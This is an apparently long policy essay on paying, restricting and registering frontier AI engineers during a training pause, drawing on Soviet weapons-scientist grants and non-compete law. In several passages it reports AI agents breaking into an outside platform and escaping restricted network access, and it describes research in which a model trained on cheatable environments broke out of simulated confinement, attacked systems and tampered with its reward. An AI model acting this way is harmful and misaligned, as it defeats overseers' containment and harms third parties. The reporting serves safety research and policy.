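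Buying back employees' shares could cost far more than any stipend. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and its value has settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If its employees held a tenth of that, their shares would be worth $130 billion, or 26 years of a $5 billion annual stipend for the whole industry. The tenth is an assumption, but even a much smaller stake would cost more than a year of the stipend. A government could instead protect only the shares that engineers are due to receive during the pause. If 5,000 engineers were each due $1 million in shares a year and the price fell by 60 percent, making up the loss would cost $3 billion a year.

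Share prices might not collapse, either. Anthropic's shares rose 8 percent, to $99, around the time it announced a delay to its next model on 30 November, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A six-week delay is weak evidence of how investors would react to a ban lasting years, and other news may have moved the price. But a general halt would also spare companies the cost of training new models while they kept selling the old ones. Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). If everyone stopped, the risk of falling behind would mostly disappear.

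Another reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, pointed to a commitment in the company's safety policy to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That reply is out of date because in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company reasoned that a careful developer who stopped alone could leave the world less safe.

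The most hostile objection is that paying frontier engineers to stay idle cannot work for long. On this view, they are scarce only because a few thousand people have ever had access to large clusters of chips, so if some companies take them off the market, others will train tens of thousands more. AI systems might also replace the missing engineers, and governments might build national laboratories. This objection seems right for a pause by one or two companies. It is much weaker under a worldwide ban, because newcomers would have no lawful cluster on which to learn, though a government that broke the ban could still train its own people.

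### What it would cost

Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026. The stipends would cost 0.7 percent of that, and about a quarter of what Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration for weapons work in fiscal year 2025.

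A $1 million stipend may be too low. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across around 4,000 employees, and that the company expected the total to grow by about $3 billion a year. On those figures, OpenAI alone would give its staff about $9 billion in stock in 2026, nearly twice the cost of the stipend for the whole industry. At the top of the market, Meta reportedly offered packages worth more than $100 million in 2025, or more than $25 million a year if spread over four years.

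| Who receives the stipend | Pay per person per year | Total per year | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 critical staff | $1 million | $0.3 billion | 0.04% |
| 5,000 staff at a bank's rate | $200,000 | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| 5,000 staff | $1 million | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 5,000 staff at roughly OpenAI's average, cash included | $2 million | $10 billion | 1.4% |
| The same, but with 50 stars | $2 million, or $25 million for the stars | $11 billion | 1.5% |
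| 10,000 staff, if the count of 5,000 is too low | $2 million | $20 billion | 2.8% |

The United States or China could afford even the cost in the last row. The comparison with the technology companies only gives a sense of scale, because a government would not have their money and a pause might make them cancel much of the investment. The length of the pause matters more than the rate of pay. At $10 billion a year, a two-decade pause would cost $200 billion, mostly for people whose skills were fading, some of whom had reached retirement age.

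Voters who earn far less would also want to know why the government was paying each AI researcher $2 million a year to avoid dangerous work. A government could lower the rate as the pause went on, but engineers would leave as it fell, probably starting with those who had the best offers.

### Whether money holds people who want to do research

Researchers often accept less money to do work they like. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared job offers that the same young biologists had received from different employers. Employers who let their scientists take part in open science, for instance by publishing, offered noticeably lower pay. Engineers who accept a stipend would be taking money to give up work they like, and some will refuse any amount a government would pay.

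Recent hiring in AI suggests the same thing. Wired reported in August 2025 that at least three researchers had left Meta's new superintelligence laboratory within about two months of its launch, and that two had returned to OpenAI. Meta was not short of money or chips. But three out of about 50 recruits is a small loss, and most of the others evidently found the offer good enough.

Many frontier engineers are also already rich. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and a listing eventually lets employees sell their shares. An engineer with $20 million is unlikely to stay in a dull job for another million.

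A stipend may therefore keep the wrong people. Engineers who support the pause would stay for modest pay, and so would those with poor offers elsewhere. The stipend would be least likely to keep the most sought-after researchers and those who think the pause is a mistake, and a violator would be looking for people who are both. Work that engineers find worth doing might keep more of them. Western governments based their programme for Soviet weapons scientists on this idea.

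### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left tens of thousands of weapons specialists with hardly any pay, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed in 1993. The Moscow centre began making grants in 1994.

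Groups of scientists proposed civilian projects, Russian officials screened them, and experts in the funding countries reviewed them. The United States paid only for projects in which at least 60 percent of the staff had weapons experience. Physics Today's *US Research Grants Are Critical to Former Soviet Weapons Scientists* (2003) quotes the physicist Frank von Hippel as saying that the money went into the scientists' own bank accounts, with some going to their institutes. Until shortly before 2003, a typical Russian scientist earned about $200 a month, so a small grant made a large difference.

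By March 1996, about 12,500 scientists and engineers had received some pay from the Moscow centre. By 2003, the two centres together had engaged more than 50,000, while the US State Department estimated that there were 30,000 to 75,000 former Soviet weapons scientists. Around 2010, the Moscow centre reported that it had engaged more than 70,000 people and spent more than $800 million on projects, or about $11,000 per person over roughly sixteen years. Paying 800 AI engineers a $1 million stipend each would use up the same $800 million in a single year.

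A committee of the US National Research Council visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. Its report, *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996), concludes that the International Science and Technology Center had met its main aim of giving weapons scientists civilian work. After years of falling pay and standing, the scientists valued the recognition as well as the money. But the committee found only limited success in connecting the institutes to a market economy, and the Center's founders had never expected one or two years of support to change a career permanently.

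On average, a grant paid for half of a scientist's time. The US General Accounting Office had pointed out in 1995 that the scientists might spend some of the rest on weapons, since most of them still worked at weapons institutes. The committee found no evidence that the Center's money supported military work. The Center's officials replied that their aim had always been to reduce the risk that scientists would sell their skills abroad, not to stop weapons research in Russia. A training pause would need to do more, because the agreement would forbid restricted research at home as well as abroad, and a half-time stipend would leave half of each AI engineer's week unaccounted for.

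The Center also had few people to check on the work. Each project manager oversaw about 16 projects, with quarterly reports and at least one visit a year. Audits at Arzamas-16, one of the two laboratories that designed Soviet nuclear weapons, sometimes took the Center's staff into classified areas, and some Russians there suspected them of looking for secrets.

### Where the scientists went

No public source gives a reliable count of the weapons scientists who left for hostile states. At Arzamas-16, which had about 20,000 staff, the committee found very little emigration. The research budget had dropped to about a quarter of its 1980s level, and the Center was paying about 1,200 people there for half their time. But the Center's grants may have had little to do with the low emigration, because the laboratory was in a remote closed city, the Russian government appeared to control its scientists'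 movements, and the country had few other jobs for them.

A former Biopreparat institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, had lost half its staff since 1990, including many of its best scientists. Those who remained did not know where the others had gone, or would not say. The committee gathered that they had moved to Western Europe or the United States or had changed profession. It saw no sign that any had gone to a hostile state, but it had no proof either way. Only 7 percent of the scientists the Center supported had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the committee thought too few given the threat. The largest number of grants had gone to the two closed nuclear laboratories, whose staff found it hardest to leave.

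A few attempts and suspected cases have become public. In late 1992 Russian officials stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport before they could fly to North Korea. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2011 that a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002 and lectured there on the physics of explosions. News reports identified him as a former researcher at Chelyabinsk-70, the other Soviet design laboratory, and he denied helping Iran to build a weapon. The exodus that Western governments feared in 1992 does not seem to have happened, but it is hard to say how much the grants helped to prevent it.

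President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the Center in 2010, when the government could again pay its own scientists and saw less reason to admit foreign sponsors to its institutes. The Center moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan in 2015. An international fund for AI engineers would also need the consent of the government whose engineers it paid, and that government would probably want the money least when it was rich or ambitious enough to want its team back.

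### A survey of Russian scientists

Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes to find out whether Western grants worked. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises Ball's December 2004 lecture on the results. Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied.

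About 21 percent said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 percent among scientists with Western grants and 25 percent among the others. (The two halves average 18.5 percent, so the figures presumably come from slightly different calculations.) Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those who had only Russian grants. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing too. Experience of weapons research made no difference. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

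With about 300 scientists in each group, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 percentage points. The selection of grant holders could explain some of it, because reviewers presumably favoured strong researchers with foreign contacts, who were likely to have better options than North Korea. Comparing grant holders with rejected applicants would have been fairer, but there were only about 70 rejected applicants and the summary does not report their answers separately. The State Department paid for the survey, through its programme for the Center, to evaluate grants it was itself funding. Scientists who depended on Western money also had some reason to give reassuring answers.

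The larger gap in the evidence is that the survey left out the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, including Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. The respondents worked in fields that could be relevant to weapons, and some had done weapons research. Scientists in the closed cities might have been more loyal than the respondents, or more desperate. A survey of AI engineers could have the same gap if the most secretive company or government laboratory refused to take part.

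People who say they would consider moving may also never move. A fifth of the respondents were open to moving, but only a handful of cases became public. If the percentages applied to 5,000 AI engineers, 600 would still consider an offer under a successful grant programme, compared with 1,250 without one. A violator might need only a few dozen of them.

### Whether the grants kept weapons institutes alive

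Some members of the US Congress complained that American money was adding to Russia's future military power. Constituents asked why the government was supporting Russian scientists while laboratories at home were laying people off, and this complaint about fairness would surely return if governments paid each other's AI engineers. The complaint about military power is more serious, because a grant that keeps weapons scientists at their institute also keeps the institute ready to design weapons.

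Physics Today quotes two supporters of the programme who more or less agreed. Thomas Neff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that the nuclear cities put some of the people they couldn't pay onto the grants, which relieved the Russian budget, and he called the programme a "holding pattern". Von Hippel thought it fair to call the programme a "welfare program", though a critically important one. He said the atomic energy ministry was keeping many more scientists than it needed because it feared that mass unemployment would destabilise the cities.

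The grants probably helped to preserve the weapons institutes, though it is hard to say by how much. The Center provided between 10 and 50 percent of the budget at some institutes the committee visited, but less than 2 percent at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow. Russia would very likely have kept its two design laboratories anyway, since it still had thousands of warheads to look after. Western governments accepted that they might be helping to preserve the institutes because they were more afraid of Russian scientists going to Iran than of their staying in Russia.

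Governments in a training pause would have to make the same choice about AI. If Washington worries mainly that Chinese know-how might reach a third country, it should be content for Beijing to pay its engineers to stay. But if it worries mainly that Beijing will restart training, stipends that hold Chinese teams together make the problem worse.

### Serving the models that already exist

Much of a frontier company's staff would hardly need a stipend, because the company could give them work in its existing business. A LessWrong commenter replying to *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* wrote that the people who keep the servers running largely don't care what the servers are doing, and that those who collect and clean data are in much the same position. The commenter expected a pause to affect a relatively small number of researchers most. Software companies often move people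 between very different teams, although they seldom move their largest teams all at once.

Customers would also still want improvements. Engineers could make existing models cheaper to run, build products on them, or develop narrow AI for tasks such as predicting protein shapes. Some of this work would keep a team in practice at running thousands of chips, but it is a poor substitute for training. A company usually answers each customer's request on a small group of chips, so one fault affects few users. In a training run, thousands of chips have to finish each step together, and a single faulty one can stop them all.

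Another commenter proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team they would join if training stopped. They doubted that a company could plan this in detail, because the work needed would depend on what had caused the pause. For example, the company would need security engineers if a model had been stolen, but people who study how models behave if a model had deceived its testers.

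### What staff did in the pauses of 2026

The two companies that paused in 2026 moved people to security and safety work. OpenAI paused after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*.

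The staff were busy throughout the pause, isolating untrusted code, restricting network access, testing their own defences and extending automatic monitoring to more of what the models did. They also continued smaller training runs and evaluations to check the new safeguards. OpenAI said that the engineering work was substantial and that the cost and delay to frontier research were great. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. The pause also disrupted safety researchers, who used the same clusters as everyone else. OpenAI gave their work priority when it moved projects to secured systems.

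OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic had begun a larger reorganisation in April, before any of these incidents became known. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what staff at a frontier company did when the company put other work aside. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.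 Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return, and most had done so by early summer.

The 150 engineers are a limited precedent. They were product engineers, who build what customers use, and most of them probably could not train a frontier model. Anthropic does not say how many researchers moved. The work also ran out within a few months, because a company can remove old access rights or retire a shared service only once. New weaknesses will keep appearing, but a pause of several years would need work that continues throughout.

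Anthropic has gone further since October, when it disclosed in its share filing that it had paused pre-training of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its models and trade secrets from theft. Amodei announced in his essay of 30 November that pre-training of the next model would start in January instead of November. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and the teams that run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These employees are much closer to the people a training pause would idle. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

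Neither company has published figures on how many people left during a pause. Staff presumably kept their salaries and knew that training would resume within weeks, so they had little reason to leave. The episodes show that a frontier company can find useful work for a hundred or more specialists at short notice, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those specialists would stay for three years.

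### Why safety research keeps training skills fresh

Some safety research consists largely of training models. One example is Anthropic's work on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. Its researchers suspected that flaws in the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, called environments, made models willing to do harmful things for a high score. They deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating.

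They then put this model through simulated versions of the summer's incidents, with another AI model standing in for computer systems that were presented to the tested model as real. The tested model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before the extra training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

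To run that experiment, the researchers had to do much of what a frontier team does in ordinary post-training, including choosing environments, keeping reinforcement learning stable on a large model and noticing when its behaviour changed. By the end of a three-year pause, a team that had spent it on such experiments would have practised all of this within the past month. The team would have had much less practice at pre-training, unless the agreement allowed large runs from scratch.

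Safety work can also leave a company better prepared than it was before the pause. In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system, flagged more than a tenth of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or openings for cheating, and fixed them before putting them back. Anthropic did this for safety, but a model that learns from working tasks will presumably also become more capable. One of the LessWrong commenters said that many safety improvements also boost capabilities.

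A government that wants its own team ready to restart would therefore gain a lot from paying for safety research, and its rival would object for the same reason. The MIRI draft's cap on post-training would limit the gain, unless the coalition's technical body approved larger runs. Negotiators could also require teams to publish what they learn from such runs, so that no country gains a private lead. That rule would be a poor one for experiments like Anthropic's, because a precise account of how to make a model attack other systems should not be public.

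## National garden leave: paying engineers not to work for others

Under national garden leave, the state would pay people who left a frontier team and bar them, for a time, from working for anyone who could use what they know. They could not give up the pay to take such a job, as they could with a retention stipend. No published proposal for an AI pause appears to set out such a scheme. Anyone designing one would have to start from contracts that companies already use and a few laws that restrict where people with sensitive knowledge may work.

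### Contracts that keep people away from rivals

In a non-compete clause, an employee promises not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. Employers usually want a promise of secrecy as well, but that is harder to enforce because, as Marx and Fleming explain in *Non-compete Agreements*, a company can easily learn where a former employee works but can seldom tell whether that person is giving away its secrets. Under garden leave, which is common in Britain, an employee who resigns stays on the payroll without working and cannot start elsewhere until the notice period ends. Garden leave is therefore always paid, while many non-competes are unpaid.

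Google DeepMind, the London-based AI laboratory, uses garden leave for its British staff. Al-Sibai's *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around* reports that the leave usually lasts six months and occasionally a year. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that the year applies to some senior researchers, and that the restrictions especially affect people working on key projects such as the Gemini model. One former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would sign someone who couldn't start sooner.

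Trading firms, whose researchers also carry valuable methods in their heads, often keep leavers out of the market for between six months and two years. They typically pay base salary, which may be a small part of what a successful trader earned. Several governments have also written rules about length and pay:

| Rule or practice | Longest usual period | Pay during it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Britain | One year | Salary |
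| Trading firms | About two years | Often base salary only |
| Massachusetts, law of 2018 | One year, or two if the employee broke a duty of loyalty or took company property | Half of base salary, or another benefit that both sides agree |
| Florida, garden leave under a law of 2025 | Four years | Base salary and benefits |
| Germany | Two years | At least half of total pay |
| China | Two years | Monthly compensation, by default 30 percent of average pay |

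Massachusetts does not let companies enforce non-competes against people they have laid off. China limits non-competes to senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. If a Chinese employer goes three months without paying the compensation owed under a non-compete, the employee can ask to be released from it.

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century. With narrow exceptions, its code voids any contract that stops someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business". Since 2024 it has also barred employers from enforcing non-competes signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. A DeepMind researcher in London may have to wait a year to join OpenAI, while a Google colleague in Mountain View could join the following week, provided they took no trade secrets.

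In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, issued a rule that would have extended something like California's ban to the whole country. It would have banned nearly all non-competes but allowed garden leave on full pay. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The court found that the FTC had no power to issue it, and in September 2025 the agency voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. It formally withdrew the rule in February 2026, according to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026). Each state therefore still sets its own rules on non-competes.

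### What happened when Michigan began to enforce non-competes

Michigan banned non-competes, much as California does, from 1905 until March 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban along with a group of old antitrust laws. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008 working paper, published in final form in 2009) found no sign that anyone intended this. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mention non-competes, and a local lawyer recalled that "we backed our way into it".

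States that enforce non-competes differ from California in many other ways, so their low turnover is weak evidence that non-competes reduce job changes. The accident let Marx, Strumsky and Fleming compare inventors in Michigan, before and after 1985, with inventors in ten states that restricted non-competes throughout. They used patent records to follow 98,468 people who had patented in one of these states before the change, and counted a change of employer when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. Job changes were becoming more common everywhere, so they estimated the law's effect from how far Michigan fell behind the other states.

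Marx and Fleming's later review found that Michigan inventors became 8.1 percent less likely to change employers, relative to the comparison group. The working paper had estimated a 19.8 percent drop for inventors outside the car industry, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. Inventors with highly specialised skills were twice as likely as others to stay with their employer. Specialists get their best offers mostly from competitors, while general software engineers can find jobs outside the industry.

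An 8 percent drop is modest. If 1,000 inventors would otherwise have changed employers, about 920 still did. But the figure covers every inventor, including those who never signed a non-compete and those who moved to companies that did not compete with their old ones. Michigan's courts also became less willing to enforce non-competes over time. One lawyer rated the state's enforcement at 1 out of 10 before the change, 8 immediately afterwards and between 4 and 6 later on. A national rule that applied to everyone in a class would probably prevent more moves than this, though we can't tell from Michigan how many more.

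Some inventors left Michigan. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, measured how often an inventor's next patent came from a new employer in a state that still refused to enforce non-competes. In Michigan the share rose from 0.24 percent before the change to 0.32 percent after it, while in the comparison states it fell from 0.20 to 0.13 percent. The difference is small, about 15 extra moves for every 10,000 patents. The result holds when moves to California are excluded, and inventors did not move more often to states that enforced non-competes.

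The increase in departures came from well-connected inventors. Among Michigan inventors with more collaborators than the median, the share making such moves rose from 0.21 to 0.51 percent, while among the rest it fell slightly. Frontier engineers work in large teams, so most would belong to the well-connected group. Marx and colleagues also met an engineer in New York whose former employer had threatened to sue when he joined a rival internet search company, so the new employer moved the job to its California office.

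Other specialists moved to different fields. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in automatic speech recognition, and a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs had left the field. Those who left described lower pay, fading skills and lost contact with former colleagues. None had been to court over the non-compete, but they obeyed it because they feared what might happen. This suggests that a rule can keep law-abiding people out of a field without much enforcement. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found a similar pattern in Michigan, where technical workers became more likely to switch industries after 1985 and earned less when they did.

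### When the state requires the leave

An employer can waive a non-compete or release the employee from it for a fee. Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company, paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive. During a training pause, a company might have no reason to enforce its non-competes, since it would be paying people it no longer needed just to keep them from competitors that were also legally barred from training.

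National garden leave would differ from company garden leave in three ways. The engineer would owe the state the duty not to work for others, so no company could waive it. The state would guarantee the pay even if the old employer went bankrupt. And the restriction would cover every employer, including foreign governments and any company the engineer might start.

Since frontier training would already be illegal, the leave would mainly stop engineers from working for lawful organisations with plenty of chips, such as cloud companies and national laboratories, or in countries outside the agreement. A narrow scheme would bar only these jobs, so engineers could still work at banks or hospitals. A broad scheme would bar all paid work, which would be simpler to check but more harmful to the people on leave.

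China already has a state-run version of garden leave for people who handle state secrets. After leaving a sensitive post, they may not freely take jobs or travel abroad for a period that can last three to five years for the most sensitive posts. American restrictions are narrower. Since 2022, former intelligence staff have had to wait 30 months before taking certain security work for foreign governments, and export rules issued the same year require Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. Neither rule provides pay for the people it restricts or stops an engineer from joining another private company at home.

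### The terms of a scheme

The law would have to define who is covered. It could do so by role, for example anyone who had worked on training a model above an agreed size in the two years before the halt, and leave an agency to draw up the list. Congress should not name the people itself, because the US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. Covering only the few hundred most critical people would be easier to defend in court, but it would leave the rest free to take any job.

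Garden leave would begin when someone left a frontier company during the pause. Engineers who stayed and did approved work would not need it. Unlike the Massachusetts law, the scheme would have to cover people who were laid off, because layoffs could easily be the main way frontier teams broke up.

The length of the leave is the hardest term to set. Ordinary garden leave lasts about a year because a trading model or product plan is usually out of date by then. During a worldwide halt, engineers' knowledge stays valuable much longer, so a one-year leave would only delay its spread, while a leave as long as the pause might last decades. A compromise would be a one-year term that the state could renew, up to perhaps three or four years, if it showed an independent panel that the engineer's knowledge was still valuable.

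Existing pay formulas would not suit engineers paid mostly in shares. Someone with a base salary of $300,000 and $1.5 million a year in shares would get $150,000 under the Massachusetts formula, less than a bank might offer. If the state guaranteed the same sum as a retention stipend, a narrow scheme could still let people earn outside pay. For example, the state could reduce a $1 million payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned elsewhere. An engineer who took a $200,000 job at a hospital would then receive $1.1 million in total, and the state would save $100,000.

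The law would also have to define the forbidden work. Marx and Fleming describe two ways companies do this. They can list the competitors an employee may not join, but the list misses companies that do not exist yet. Or they can name a field of work, but the boundaries of a technical field are vague. The state could do both, listing all operators of large computing clusters and banning work on methods for training general-purpose models. An engineer unsure about a job could ask for a ruling, and a deadline of, say, 30 days would stop officials from refusing by not answering.

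Penalties would work best if they fell mainly on employers. A cloud company has lawyers and assets and would have to explain why it had hired someone on the list. Harsh penalties for engineers could drive them into hiding, which would make them much harder for inspectors to monitor. Some of the speech recognition engineers hid from their former employers, and one new employer kept them out of its telephone directory. Prison might still be appropriate for someone who knowingly joined a secret frontier project.

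The state would also need to remove any contract terms that might keep engineers from talking to inspectors. DeepMind staff in Britain protested in the autumn of 2026 about a clause that barred them for life from criticising Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google dropped the post-employment restriction from new hires' contracts but did not amend existing ones. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to safety, but one employee still feared the clause would intimidate people.

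Engineers would need ways out of the scheme. They could appeal on grounds of hardship, or because their knowledge had become public. China's three-month rule would also protect them by letting them leave if the state stopped paying for three months. But the scheme would then depend on the state's budget. The federal shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, and one twice as long would bring all the American engineers in the scheme close to release. Paying them through a trust, like the one that could protect a stipend, would reduce that risk.

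A government could also release all its engineers from garden leave on the same day to restart training, so other countries would want the agreement to require notice of any general release. Twelve months' notice would match the MIRI draft's notice period for withdrawal.

A pause could send experienced foreign engineers abroad just when the government wanted to know where they were. Many frontier engineers in the United States hold work visas, and someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Congress could create a visa that stayed valid during garden leave. But it could not reasonably keep people who wanted to go home, so their own governments would have to enforce the restriction and perhaps take over the pay. If an engineer's home country had not joined the agreement, the United States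 could offer little except money and permanent residence.

### Between an intact team and a dispersed one

Engineers on garden leave stay away from rivals, but they stop practising and working together, and the speech recognition interviews suggest that their skills and contacts fade. However, the state can reach them through payroll and they have few other commitments, so a company could call them back sooner than people who had settled into new careers.

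The table adds garden leave to the earlier comparison of restart times. It assumes that people on leave return in two months, compared with six for a dispersed team, and that both groups need three months of trials.

| Course | Restart if the cluster takes four months | Restart if the cluster takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Intact team | 5 months | 13 months |
| National garden leave | 7 months | 15 months |
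| Dispersal | 9 months | 15 months |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that leave allows a faster restart than dispersal only if hardware is ready before people are. A government that wants to be able to resume quickly would do better to keep its team at work. Leave suits a government that cares more about keeping know-how away from others and can accept a slower restart.

Broad leave also creates a risk that engineers would continue AI research privately. Hundreds of experts would have a good income, plenty of free time and no colleagues to notice what they were doing. Someone with $1 million a year could afford eight chips, which would have been enough for about half of the advances Barnett studied. A narrow scheme would reduce this risk, since most engineers would take ordinary jobs and have less free time.

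### Idleness, the courts and early departures

Some engineers would see paid idleness as a punishment for having been good at their work. A 28-year-old who spent four years on leave would lose a good part of a career, even though the complaint that a year is "forever in AI" loses some force when the whole field has stopped. Britain's Court of Appeal recognised a similar harm in 1998, when it held that the bookmaker William Hill could not keep a senior dealer idle during his notice unless his contract allowed it, because his skills needed frequent exercise. These harms are a good argument for the narrow scheme.

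American courts would probably accept a narrow scheme too, if Congress passed it. Since the 1930s they have usually upheld economic restrictions on occupations when a legislature had a plausible reason. The ban on involuntary servitude would prevent the government from forcing a team to keep working, but not from paying people to stay away from certain jobs. Paying engineers would also weaken a claim that the government had taken their livelihood without compensation. The scheme would be most vulnerable in court if it stopped engineers from teaching or publishing, because that would restrict speech as well as employment.

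California's law voiding non-compete contracts would not be much of an obstacle, because a national scheme would rest on a federal statute, which overrides state law. But the failure of the non-compete rule shows that a federal agency could not safely create the scheme on its own authority. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the rule would have extinguished 30 million contracts and overridden the laws of all 50 states. A scheme for 5,000 engineers would be far smaller, but it would also displace state law, so Congress would have to authorise it clearly.

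Early departures are a more serious practical problem. Michigan's change is good evidence because it surprised everyone, but the surprise also meant that nobody could leave in advance. Congress would debate a national scheme in public for months, and the best-connected engineers would have the most foreign offers and the most reason to take them before the law came into force.

A government could respond by backdating the rule to cover anyone who held a frontier job on the day the bill was introduced. The rule would then cover people who had moved to another American company, and perhaps let the government go after the American assets of people who had gone abroad, but it would not bring back engineers who had moved to Abu Dhabi. David Neeleman, whom Southwest Airlines had dismissed, obeyed a five-year non-compete by working outside the United States, then returned to launch JetBlue. An engineer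 could do the same in any country that had chips but had not adopted the scheme. National garden leave would therefore hold people much better if the countries with large computing clusters adopted it together on the day the pause began.

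## Registries of key personnel

A government that pays engineers to stay out of certain jobs first has to know who they are and where they work. Article IX of the MIRI draft would have each state empower an agency to stay in touch with researchers in fields close to restricted research, explain what the ban covers, and penalise anyone who broke it. The agency would also run a secure channel for people who made a restricted discovery by accident. The draft includes monitoring the employment of former frontier researchers only in a list of methods that the coalition's technical body "could" adopt.

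Scher and colleagues think such monitoring may be feasible because there are so few top researchers. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which knew where its scientists worked partly because it paid them. Scher later expected an agreement to require high-risk individuals, as well as organisations, to declare themselves to the verification authority.

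An agency that relies only on its relationships with researchers will know the ones who answer its calls, but it may not notice when others stop answering. A registry would give it a fixed list to check against.

### How a registry would run

The law could set the criteria for entry, and the agency could draw up the list from company records from a cut-off date before the pause. The agency would notify each person listed and let them contest their inclusion. An entry would need little more than the person's name, speciality, team before the pause, current employer and contact details.

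Keeping entries current would be fairly easy for ordinary jobs. American employers must already report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and the reports go into a national directory that officials use mainly to find parents who owe child support. Chinese employers must register new staff for social insurance within 30 days. An agency could match its list against these records every month without contacting the engineers, though Congress would have to permit this use of the American directory. The matching would miss freelancers and people who had moved abroad, who would have to report changes themselves.

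Most job changes should require only an update to the engineer's registry entry. If an engineer joined an organisation with a large cluster, the agency could alert the auditors there. If four members of one former team joined the same small logistics firm, someone should probably visit it. An engineer who left a job and had no new one on record would get a telephone call, and a visit if the call failed.

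Access to the list could be limited to a few officials and to judges hearing appeals. An employer checking whether it could lawfully hire someone would, with the applicant's consent, get only a yes or no. Entries could lapse after three years unless the agency showed that the person's skills still mattered, and the whole list should lapse when the pause ended.

### Whose names go on the list

The people who matter most to a restart probably number in the hundreds, but nobody has a list of them. An agency could ask managers to name about 150 people, use company payrolls to list the roughly 5,000 technical staff, or include all 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences.

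The table compares these options using invented figures. In this example, 300 people are critical, one official can check 440 entries a year at half a day each, and 15 percent of the people listed change jobs every year. We also assume that managers choose only critical people, that payrolls include 90 percent of all critical people, and that 60 percent of all critical people go to conferences.

| List | Officials needed | Job changes a year | Critical people missed | People listed who are not critical |
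|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, chosen by managers | Fewer than 1 | About 23 | 150 | 0 |
| 5,000, from payrolls | 11 | 750 | 30 | 4,730 |
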